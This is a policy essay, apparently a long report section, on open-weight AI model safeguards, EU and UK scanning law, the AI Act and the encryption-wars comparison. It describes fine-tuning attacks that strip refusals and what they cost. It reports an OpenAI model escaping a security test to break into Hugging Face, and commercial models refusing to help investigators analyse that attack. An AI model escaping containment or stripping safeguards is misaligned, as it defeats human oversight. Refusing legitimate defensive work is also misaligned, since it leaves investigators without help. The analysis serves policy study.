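Nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than it costs to train an equally capable model without it. Pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 H100 hours, or roughly $43,000 at October's price, so no safeguard on that model could impose a higher computing cost on someone able to train a replacement. The limit is lower if another company publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard, because the attacker can download that one.

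The direction of the argument is more convincing than its numbers. Rental prices have recently risen, with one-year contracts for an H100 going from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Better training methods mainly make it cheaper to train a new model, not necessarily to fine-tune one that someone has already downloaded, so they lower the ceiling faster than the cost of removing a particular safeguard. The factor of 4.2 is therefore too pessimistic for removal costs unless attackers also find ways to fine-tune with much less computation.

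The reply to this argument is that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. A delay of a year or two gives software companies time to repair flaws and health agencies time to prepare for an outbreak. Some people will give up if they have to rent processors, collect data and repeat a failed attempt, especially if they turned to the model because they lacked technical skill.

TamperBench offers some evidence that safeguards can resist weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. Tuning the settings of one defence, Booster, reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength attack, no setting of either defence they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82. Qi and colleagues think safeguards may be worth having even if they protect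 only against weaker threats, such as a company accidentally removing refusals while adapting a model to its own work.

However, the added effort stops far fewer people once one attacker shares a modified model, and people have already shared thousands of models modified to remove refusals. Models modified for hazardous biology may be shared less, because fewer people want them and those who succeed in making them have reasons to keep quiet. The added effort is therefore most useful against an attacker who has to find the data, do the training and check the answers alone. It offers little protection against a well-funded group, which could afford any of the amounts in the cost table.

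## What the law asks of providers who cannot see use

The law partly determines whether a provider adopts any of these substitutes, but a law against misuse is hard to apply to a provider that cannot see the misuse. The European Union has been working on this problem for private messages for more than four years. Most of the rules for published AI weights are newer or still in draft.

### The EU's plan to order scanning

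The European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse on 11 May 2022. Under the proposal, an authority could issue a detection order requiring a provider to search users' content for abuse images and grooming. The provider would report what it found to a new EU Centre, which would inform Europol or the national police if it confirmed the suspicion.

The Commission's draft made no exception for encrypted messengers such as Signal, Threema and WhatsApp. Tuchtfeld (2022) pointed out that they would have the same duty as other providers but no technical means of searching messages in transit. They could comply only by having the app check messages before encrypting them. The draft did not ban end-to-end encryption, so the Commission could still praise it there as an important tool, but any encrypted service that received an order would have had to use this kind of client-side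 scanning.

An EU law needs the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It accepted detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval, and it excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from them.

The EU governments needed two more years to agree on a negotiating position. Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that their own legal service considered it unlawful to scan private communications without suspicion. In autumn 2025 the Council of the EU (2025) discussed resolving this by deleting the articles on detection orders and making an existing temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent. The governments adopted this as their position on 26 November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported opposition from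 the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Poland.

The Council's version would still require providers to assess and then reduce the risk that people use their services to share abuse images or groom children. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* describes three risk categories and the possibility that high-risk services would have to help develop new protective technology.

EFF welcomed the end of forced scanning but noted that the Council's text listed "voluntary activities" among the ways to reduce risk. A provider could choose its own measures, but an authority would decide whether they were good enough, so a service with few other ways to reduce risk might have to scan in practice. EFF wanted an explicit statement that client-side scanning is incompatible with encryption.

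| Text | Who decides to search | Whose messages | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2022 | An authority, by order | Any user of the service | Covered |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | A judge, by order | Particular users or groups under suspicion | Excluded |
| Council's position, 2025 | The provider | Any user of the service | Excluded |
| Interim regulation, July 2026 | The provider | Any user of the service | Excluded |

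### How the permission to scan lapsed and returned

Voluntary scanning needs legal permission in the EU because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. Since December 2020, the directive has covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies. The EU passed a temporary exception in 2021 to let providers keep scanning for child abuse, and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

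In December 2025 the Commission asked to extend the exception by two years. Parliament wanted a much narrower exception, and two rounds of talks in March 2026 failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension, and the exception expired on 3 April. Some large companies kept scanning, which Meister describes as illegal from April at the latest.

The Council then revived the proposal, although Parliament had already voted it down. The Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a note to national ambassadors dated 22 June, acknowledged that this would be unprecedented. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject the revived text, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026).

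The text survived because Parliament was at its second reading, where rejection requires a majority of all members, present or absent. With all 720 seats filled, that is 361 votes, so the opponents were 47 short. EDRi's *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* argues that the vote still sends a signal to the negotiators of the permanent law, since they cannot count on the same rule.

Members also passed two amendments to protect end-to-end encrypted messages. An amendment at second reading needs the same majority of all members, so protecting encryption had wider support than ending voluntary scanning. The Council accepted the amendments on 23 July, and the text became Regulation 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028.

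### What the interim regulation permits

Regulation 2026/1881 doesn't oblige anyone to scan. It lifts two confidentiality rules for providers that choose to look for abuse images or grooming and meet its conditions. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) sets out these conditions, including:

- A person must confirm a suspected new abuse image or a suspected case of grooming before the provider reports it. The rule does not cover matches with known images.
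- Software that scans text may detect patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to deduce what the conversation is about.
- Providers may not scan audio.
- Providers must publish their error rates, the number of cases they found and the outcome of users' complaints.

The condition on text is hard to reconcile with grooming detection, which depends on understanding a conversation. The reporting duties are more promising. Member states must publish how many reports their police receive, how many children they identify and how many offenders the courts convict. Levy and Robinson lacked a clear link between company reports and police results in Britain. The new figures will give both sides of the debate better data, though they won't prove that a particular report led to a conviction. Euronews cited German police data in which half of all reports had no criminal relevance.

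Article 1(3) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The future tense matters for client-side scanning, because a photograph that someone has chosen in WhatsApp but not yet sent is still readable. A narrower exclusion might have allowed scanning at that point, but this wording puts the photograph outside the permission because the app will encrypt it.

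The exclusion limits a permission to scan, so its effect depends on the underlying ePrivacy Directive. A provider that scanned encrypted messages on users' phones could not rely on the interim regulation and would need another justification under the Directive. A provider that drops end-to-end encryption can use the permission. Meta withdrew it from Instagram direct messages in May, so new messages there have been eligible for voluntary scanning since the regulation took effect. The words "has been" in the exclusion suggest that messages encrypted before the withdrawal remain excluded.

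### In scope, with no duty to give access

Accounts of the permanent regulation seem to conflict on whether it covers encrypted communications. Meister reported on 12 June 2026 that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the law's scope. Ten days later, a Council of the EU note recorded a provisional agreement that the law would cover encrypted communications but would not require providers to decrypt data or create access to it.

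The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the law. One part covers detection, which means searching users' content. An earlier paper from the Council of the EU (2026), written before talks in April, noted that Parliament and the governments both excluded end-to-end encrypted communications from detection. The rest covers tasks such as assessing and reducing risks and reporting abuse that a provider learns about. An encrypted messenger can do all of these without reading messages in transit.

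Suppose WhatsApp found that adults were using its groups to approach children. If the risk rules covered WhatsApp, it would have to respond, perhaps by limiting who can add a child to a group or by making it easier to report these adults. It would not have to scan the groups' messages. Meister's account is therefore right about searches but too broad for the regulation as a whole, at least as the June note describes it.

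However, a promise that providers have no duty to create access protects them only from being ordered to create it. It doesn't stop a provider from choosing to install a scanner. A different rule, such as Article 1(3), protects users from that by withholding permission to scan encrypted messages.

The Irish government, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, proposed in late November to drop this explicit protection from the permanent rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes the proposal, drawing on a leaked document and a warning by the German Bar Association. The association fears that providers could then scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them. Even if the rules still promised that providers have no duty to give access, that would not prevent such scanning.

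Dropping the protection would not automatically make such scanning lawful. A court might still find it disproportionate, and the Council's lawyers already have doubts about general searches of unencrypted messages. But users would have to rely on a court's judgment instead of the plain exclusion in the interim regulation.

### The talks before 8 December

The permanent regulation was still under negotiation on 5 December 2026, with the next meeting planned for 8 December. The three institutions had provisionally agreed on most of the less disputed parts, including nearly all the rules for the EU Centre. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a meeting at the end of September ended without agreement on scanning private chats.

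Parliament's negotiators want searches to target particular users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material. Most governments want to keep voluntary scanning but disagree about what it should cover. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks* (2026), lists at least nine countries that want scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches for known images only.

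The governments also object that the scanning orders in Parliament's plan may add little in practice, because police who already suspect someone can demand that person's data from the provider and examine it themselves. This objection is weaker for encrypted services, since the provider has no readable messages to hand over. But Parliament's targeted orders wouldn't help there either, because its plan excludes encrypted messages.

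One compromise under discussion would combine voluntary scanning of everyone with compulsory searches of particular users. Critics reject it because Parliament accepted targeted orders mainly to replace general scanning. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Irish presidency considered bringing in the leaders of Parliament's political groups because Parliament's negotiators would not change their position. The presidency denied contacting the leaders.

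National ambassadors discussed a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. The day before, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU to abandon untargeted scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law.

If the talks fail, the interim regulation and its exclusion for encrypted messages will stay in force until April 2028. Even if the talks succeed quickly, new duties might not apply to providers for years. In June the Council wanted voluntary searches to start at once, most duties to apply after 24 months and reporting duties after 48. Parliament wanted most provisions to apply immediately.

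### Britain's power to require scanning

Britain has passed a law that could require services to scan encrypted messages. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, whether users share it publicly or privately. For terrorist content, the power covers only public material. If no suitable technology exists, Ofcom can instead order the service to make its best efforts to develop or find it.

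Ofcom must take several steps before it issues such a notice:

1. The Secretary of State approves minimum standards of accuracy for the technology.
2. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits a product that meets the standards.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the service from a skilled person.
4. Ofcom warns the company and considers its response.
5. Ofcom decides that the notice is necessary and proportionate, taking account of privacy, freedom of expression and less intrusive alternatives.

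Section 121 doesn't mention encryption, so it neither exempts encrypted services nor expressly requires them to break their encryption. While the bill was before Parliament, Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a government minister, Stephen Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where technically feasible and where accredited technology existed. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government insisted that its policy had not changed.

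The minister's assurance depends on what "technically feasible" means. Apple's 2021 design shows that a company can build software that checks photos on a phone. If ministers meant scanning that leaves users as secure and private as before, Abelson and colleagues would say that no such method exists. Section 121 doesn't settle the question, because the phrase comes from the minister's speech. A court would look first at the Act's tests of accuracy, necessity and proportionality.

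Ofcom cannot require accredited technology until a minister has approved accuracy standards and a product has met them. From December 2024 to March 2025, Ofcom consulted on draft standards and on guidance for using its power to require the technology. It proposed that a product could qualify through an audit of the evidence for its performance, possibly together with independent testing.

A single error rate would be a poor standard, since even a low one can produce mostly false alerts when abuse images are rare. The standard would need to depend on how common those images are on the service and what happens after an alert.

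If a British notice required WhatsApp to scan messages in Britain, the company could not rely on the EU's interim regulation to run the same scanner in France. It might have to maintain separate versions of its app and decide which rules apply when someone in London writes to someone in Paris.

India's IT Rules of 2021 require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or another competent authority orders it, though only for serious offences and only if less intrusive means would fail. The service doesn't have to disclose the content of messages, but it must be able to trace a message back through the people who forwarded it, which many encrypted services cannot do.

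### Open-weight models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, whether developers host them or publish their weights. As De Gregorio notes, the Act applies if the model is available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Uploading the weights to a popular download site is enough to make the model available there. A Chinese company such as Moonshot can therefore have the same duties as a French one.

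The Act gives open models a partial exemption. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and its weights and basic information about it must be public. Its developer then does not have to prepare some of the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk".

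The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights would cross this line after training on about

10²⁵ / (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³

tokens, or 24 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues' models used about 2.3 × 10²², roughly 440 times less than the threshold, although the unfiltered one knew a good deal about hazardous biology. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do, but it has to notice the model first.

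De Gregorio considers the open-source exemption dangerously ambiguous. Hardly any open-weight model qualifies if "open source" includes publishing the training data, but very capable models might escape scrutiny if publishing the weights is enough. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption under either definition, so the remaining gap is models that are dangerous in one field but fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

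Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act: to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them with fines was due to start a year later.

Publishing the weights changes what the duties can achieve. Testing works as well as it does for a hosted model, though attacks on the weights matter more. Protecting the weights from theft has no purpose once anyone can download them. Incident reporting becomes much harder because the developer doesn't see the incidents. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't recall copies on other people's computers.

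### What the Code of Practice expects

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

De Gregorio objected that the measures in the third draft of the Code for securing unreleased weights and monitoring a model in use did nothing about weights that were already public. The final version partly addresses this by requiring safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, and by instructing developers to consider how they will release the model. A refusal that a few dozen training examples can remove might be acceptable on a hosted service that blocks such training, but inadequate in openly released weights, which anyone can change.

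The Code's possible safeguards include filtering the training data and opening access in stages. For monitoring, a developer can search public software repositories, forums and collections of known malware for signs of misuse. This might reveal an exploit with recognisable traces of a model, but not the many requests that leave no public trace.

Before release, a developer that follows the Code decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. The Code doesn't specify how much effort a safeguard has to withstand, so much depends on how strictly it is read. A lenient reading could accept any safeguard that slows down a beginner. A strict reading could rule out publishing any model with a seriously dangerous ability, because all 21 models in TamperBench failed under strong fine-tuning attacks.

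Someone who removes a model's safeguards will usually have no duties as a provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 0.06%. The threshold spares small companies that adapt a model for ordinary work, and anyone who uses an altered model to commit a crime is still liable for the crime. But the first developer remains the main party that can be held to account under the Act for what others might do with the weights.

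### American bills and Chinese export rules

The United States has no comparable federal law. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a refusal can be fully effective only before they are public. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend more on how the regulator used its power to block a model and whether it acted before the weights were public.

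The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Writing about an earlier Californian bill, De Gregorio argued that broad liability favours closed models, because developers who publish weights cannot watch or control what users do. This argument is strongest if developers must pay for harm that occurs after someone else deliberately removes a safeguard, and weaker if they are liable only for neglecting tests they could have run before publication.

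AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft proposal of October 2026 would control exports of 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but would not cover giving foreigners access to one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

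The draft thus treats using a technology separately from possessing it. It exempts technology that is already public because a licence can't bring it back. The simpler process for new releases suggests that a Chinese developer might need permission before publishing a restricted model, though the government says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

### Orders, chosen measures and approval before release

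An order to use a particular detection method gives the authority control over its accuracy and over who is searched, and a court can examine the order before the search begins. Compulsion doesn't necessarily mean more surveillance. If a service has 100 million users, ten court orders that each name 50 people would require the provider to search 500 of them, while a general permission to scan voluntarily would let it search them all. Parliament and the Council disagree more about how many people may be searched than about the words "voluntary" and "mandatory".

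A legal order to use a detection method is effective only where the method can run. On an encrypted service, it has to run on the user's device, with all the risks of client-side scanning. For a downloaded model, there is no suitable place to run it, because the user can run the weights without the detector. For the same reason, De Gregorio would place any duty to watermark AI output on companies that offer applications to the public, not on developers of open-weight models.

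A law that tells providers to reduce risk but lets them choose the method can cover services that work very differently. WhatsApp could use metadata to find suspicious accounts. Signal keeps almost no metadata, but it could make it harder for strangers to contact people. But neither companies nor their users know in advance what an authority will accept. EFF fears that this uncertainty will push messaging services towards scanning, and it could also push cautious AI developers towards keeping their weights private.

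Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by specifying the kind of attacker a safeguard must withstand, as Qi and colleagues propose for tests. For example, they might require that restoring a dangerous ability cost at least $100,000 and take specialist knowledge. Few existing safeguards would pass, but developers would know what they had to prove. Regulators would need to revise the amount regularly as attacks get cheaper.

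Requiring a decision before release suits open-weight models best, because the developer still has full control of the model at that point. It also relies most heavily on forecasts of misuse. A regulator that wrongly approves a hosted model can order changes the next day, but it cannot undo the release of open weights. Wrongly refusing a release also does harm, because it denies the model to hospitals, researchers and security teams, and nobody learns whether the feared misuse would have happened.

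De Gregorio would base such decisions on specific abilities demonstrated in tests, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, and use computing thresholds only as a rough guide. The regulator would still have to decide whether to compare a new model with those already available. If it approved every model that was no more dangerous than an existing one, a single reckless release anywhere would lower the standard for everyone. If it ignored existing models, it might block one that attackers could easily replace.

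## How far the comparison between encryption and open weights holds

A common argument against stopping companies from publishing model weights is that governments tried this with encryption in the 1990s and failed. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes starts with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls work fairly well for machines that officials can count and trace but badly for software, which people can copy. Governments learned this when they tried to contain strong encryption. Gomes concludes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium.

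Gomes expects a ban on open models to push users towards channels that nobody monitors, and proposes controlling the chips that models run on instead, because chips are physical. But Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, which shows that people evade controls on physical goods too. In another source Gomes cites, a survey, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff used forbidden AI tools. Those were public tools, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if they lost access to open weights.

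Other writers use the same history to oppose restrictions more broadly. *America Should Out-Open China*, published by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, calls the dispute over open models "the first Crypto War all over again". It treats open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as one fight over whether a lawful technology may exist without a chokepoint that governments can use. In July 2026 JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, cited the encryption disputes of the 1990s to argue against banning Chinese open models. He urged governments, in a piece for the Atlantic Council think tank, to regulate what people do rather than the code they use.

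### The Clipper Chip

The best-known episode of that history began when the telephone company AT&T prepared to sell a $1,295 device that encrypted phone calls. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which designed an alternative that police could listen to. The government announced it in 1993. The Clipper Chip was tamper-resistant hardware with key escrow, meaning that someone else held a spare key. According to Monteiro's account, it worked roughly like this:

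1. The chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit session key.
2. It also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key, locked with a key unique to that chip, and the chip's identification number. A key common to all the chips locked the whole field.
3. Police who were allowed to tap the call used the common key to open the field and read the chip's number.
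4. Two government agencies each held one part of that chip's unique key. With both parts, the police could recover the session key and listen.

Nobody had to buy the chip. The government hoped to make it the standard by buying large numbers itself, and the Department of Justice alone bought 9,000 phones containing it.

In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how callers could use the NSA's cipher while giving the police a fake access field that was useless to them. The receiving chip tested the field with a 16-bit checksum, which a random fake passes once in 65,536 attempts on average, so a computer could find a fake that passed in under an hour.

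The flaw made the front page of the New York Times, but Monteiro doesn't think it caused Clipper's failure. Opponents campaigned mainly on the harm to innovation and trade, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition that also warned about privacy. Clipper required a special chip at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing. American companies also expected foreign customers to refuse a product that gave Washington, but not their own governments, access to their calls.

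### Copying, switching and starting from nothing

The comparison is strongest after publication, because anyone with an encryption program or a weights file can pass on a perfect copy. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many others signed, defends open models but concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

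A determined user can also switch to an unrestricted alternative in both cases. Switching is easier with models, because someone who leaves a messaging app has to persuade their contacts to follow. But models differ greatly in what they can do, so an unrestricted one may not be good enough for the user's purpose. This is less of a problem with encryption, since free programs protect a message about as well as expensive ones.

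The comparison is much weaker for making new models. A good programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published description. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) add in *Open-Access AI* that companies such as Meta publish weights but withhold the training data. Outsiders can adjust such a model but can't rebuild it on a different design or produce its successor. Governments trying to restrict encryption in the 1990s had to deal with everyone who could program, while stopping the next generation of open models would mean dealing with a small number of companies, although several of the most important are in China.

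Muffett's *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* compares weights with the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities received the code under strict licences but largely ignored them and passed copies around. Around 1995, Linux, a free replacement, became good enough to make the secrecy irrelevant. By Muffett's dates, this took about 20 years, and it happened because programmers could write a replacement without a data centre.

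Running a model also takes more computing power than running an encryption program, which works on any phone. A model the size of Kimi K3 fills the memory of dozens of data centre processors. But smaller models already run on ordinary computers, and Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Any check that relies on expensive hardware will therefore stop working for today's models, though it may still work for whichever models are newest by then.

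### What the safeguards do to people

The table compares a photo scanner, like the one Apple designed, with removing knowledge from a model by data filtering or unlearning.

| Question | Scanner on a phone | Knowledge removed from weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do to an innocent user? | Checks private pictures | Withholds some knowledge |
| Can the company change it later? | Yes, through an update | Only in new versions, which users can decline |
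| Who can audit it? | Mostly selected organisations, because the list is secret | Anyone can test the model, but the filter and training data may be secret |
| Who picks what is forbidden? | Child safety organisations, within limits set by law | Usually the developer |
| Where does the harm lie? | In possessing and spreading a picture | In using an ability the model provides |

A filtered model searches nobody, but it still limits what innocent users can do. Coin Center describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused to process the malicious commands, so the investigators finished the job on their own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A hosted provider could have lifted the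 restriction for them. If GLM's developer had removed knowledge of attacks from the weights, changing an account setting could not have restored it in time.

Developers can't update weights that people have already downloaded, which protects users as well as attackers. A government that gains control of a scanner can expand its target list for every phone at once, but it can't remove a subject from downloaded models. It can press developers to remove one from the next model, and Chinese developers already train their models to avoid some political subjects. Users can find such gaps by asking questions, though, and can sometimes repair them. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published a version of China's DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

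Leaving the choice to developers produces uneven rules. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one with little testing. Scanners for known abuse images have a firmer basis for deciding what to forbid, because the images themselves are illegal, whereas knowing how a virus infects a cell is legal and many people need to know it.

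The usefulness of a partial safeguard also depends on where the harm lies. Every time someone passes on an abuse image, they harm the person in it again, so a scanner that stops half of the transfers prevents much of that harm. A safeguard that stops half of the people who want a bioweapon may still leave one who succeeds. Partial protection is more useful against hacking, where many attackers each do limited damage. Image models that produce sexual pictures of children involve both kinds of harm, since the model gives people an ability and its output is illegal to spread.

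### Are safeguards in the weights a form of client-side scanning?

A critic of both could compare weight-level safeguards in AI models to client-side scanning in encrypted messaging. Both put a restriction into something the user holds, because the company can no longer apply it on a server. Both are designed on the assumption that the user may be an adversary, and neither helps a user who wants what it restricts. An expert with full control of the device can try to remove either.

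A scanner gets information about what a user has, and often passes it on. A model trained on filtered data doesn't compare requests with a list, and no one learns what its user asked. It is closer to a chemistry book whose publisher left out a chapter. Readers may object to the omission, but the publisher isn't watching them read. So the deepest objection to scanning, that it searches people nobody suspects, doesn't apply to filtering training data.

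Refusals come closer to client-side scanning because the model responds to the content of each request, but when a model on the user's own computer refuses, no one else is notified, much like Apple's nudity warnings on children's phones. Self-destructing models restrict how people can modify them, which people may reasonably resent, but that is not surveillance. Critics' fears about client-side scanning would apply if a model's software secretly sent suspicious requests to the developer or the police.

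### Did every restriction on encryption fail?

The history of encryption doesn't prove that restrictions on open models would be useless. The Clipper chip failed, but it was a voluntary product that lost in the market. Schnapper-Casteras notes that the push against encryption never led to an outright ban. That is a reason to doubt that governments will ban open models, but it also means we can't tell from the 1990s whether a ban on encryption would have worked.

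American export controls are a better test, because companies had to obey them. In practice, they stopped companies from exporting products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so an 80-bit key like Clipper's takes about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many guesses as a 40-bit key. Monteiro reports that companies often sold one version worldwide, so Americans got weak encryption too. In 1996 the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, concluded that the government was indirectly restricting encryption at home through export controls. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for years before the government loosened them.

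For wiretapping, a delay of a few years only postponed the problem. A delay could help more against AI misuse if defenders use the time to repair software. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives their developers time to warn everyone else. He still opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He expects criminals to cause a serious but limited disaster with an open model, after which governments will quickly ban open models. If he is right about the politics, the ban will come too late to recall the model used in the disaster.

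Clipper's trouble with foreign customers has a close parallel in AI. In 2026 the US Commerce Department banned exports of Claude Fable 5 and then reversed the decision. According to an article in Lawfare, the episode damaged trust among users worldwide, and even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Once a government has shown that it can cut off access to a hosted model, foreigners have a reason to want an open-weight model, which it can't cut off.

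The history of encryption therefore supports less than advocates of the comparison claim. Governments have little hope of controlling a file the public already has, and they struggle to impose a worse product on people who can choose a better one. But this does not show that a restriction must fail when it applies to a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and has not yet released it.

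### Release in stages

Staged release is the last check a developer can make before giving up its chokepoint. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving riskier models only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could use a sandbox, a closed environment where people can work with the model but can't copy its weights.

Casper and colleagues describe a further option, in which the user's computer runs some of a model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can watch for unexpected uses, but the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. Users may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, which is easy if those layers are only a small part of the model.

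Staged release shows only how early users behave, so it doesn't reveal anyone who waits until the weights are public to misuse them. Giving selected people the weights is also riskier than letting them use the model on a server, because after one leak the developer can no longer control who has the weights. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download.

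The stages also have to last long enough to learn from. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is long enough to catch an obvious fault, but far too short for other companies to fix all the software flaws a new model might find.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Once a model is published, most people download it from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The site's operators can see the files, their descriptions, the uploader's account and the number of downloads. They can also run their own tests and remove a model that someone has altered for abuse. But Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes, and Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Models openly labeled "uncensored" are easy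 to find, but an uploader can choose a different name.

Researchers are developing ways to tell from the weights whether one model descends from another. A hosting site could use these methods to recognise a banned model that someone had renamed and slightly retrained. This resembles perceptual hashing, though it can raise fewer privacy objections because the uploader has chosen to make the file public. But this check would not cover copies kept elsewhere or what people do with a model after downloading it.

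Cloud providers, which rent out computers, are in a better position to notice use. They know who pays, how many processors the customer rents and for how long. They could check customers' identities and ask about unusually large jobs. They normally don't inspect customers' data, with good reason, since a hospital, for example, may be processing patient records.

A cloud provider could use billing records to spot someone renting hundreds of processors to retrain a model like Kimi K3. It could hardly distinguish the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, which used two processors for 17 hours, from a student's project. The provider would learn more by reading customers' data, but that would raise the same privacy problem as scanning messages. It would also miss everyone who uses their own computer, which programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make easy by running compressed models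 on ordinary hardware.

### Controls in the chips

Gomes hopes to close this gap with a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use follows certain rules. Gomes proposes three to begin with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
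- The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- Chips would have to report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they missed a report.

The records would help a government see who is training large models, but they would miss most attacks on safeguards. If the threshold were 10²³ operations, which the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would fall below it by a factor of roughly 8,000. Gomes makes the same criticism of the EU's rules on modified models. Under the rule about registered installations, a model could run only where an authority had registered it, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

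The rules would also apply only to new chips, and older ones would keep working for years. Gomes replies that the share of uncontrolled computing would shrink as people replaced their hardware, much as countries phased out leaded petrol. That is plausible for data centres, but less so for desktop computers running small models.

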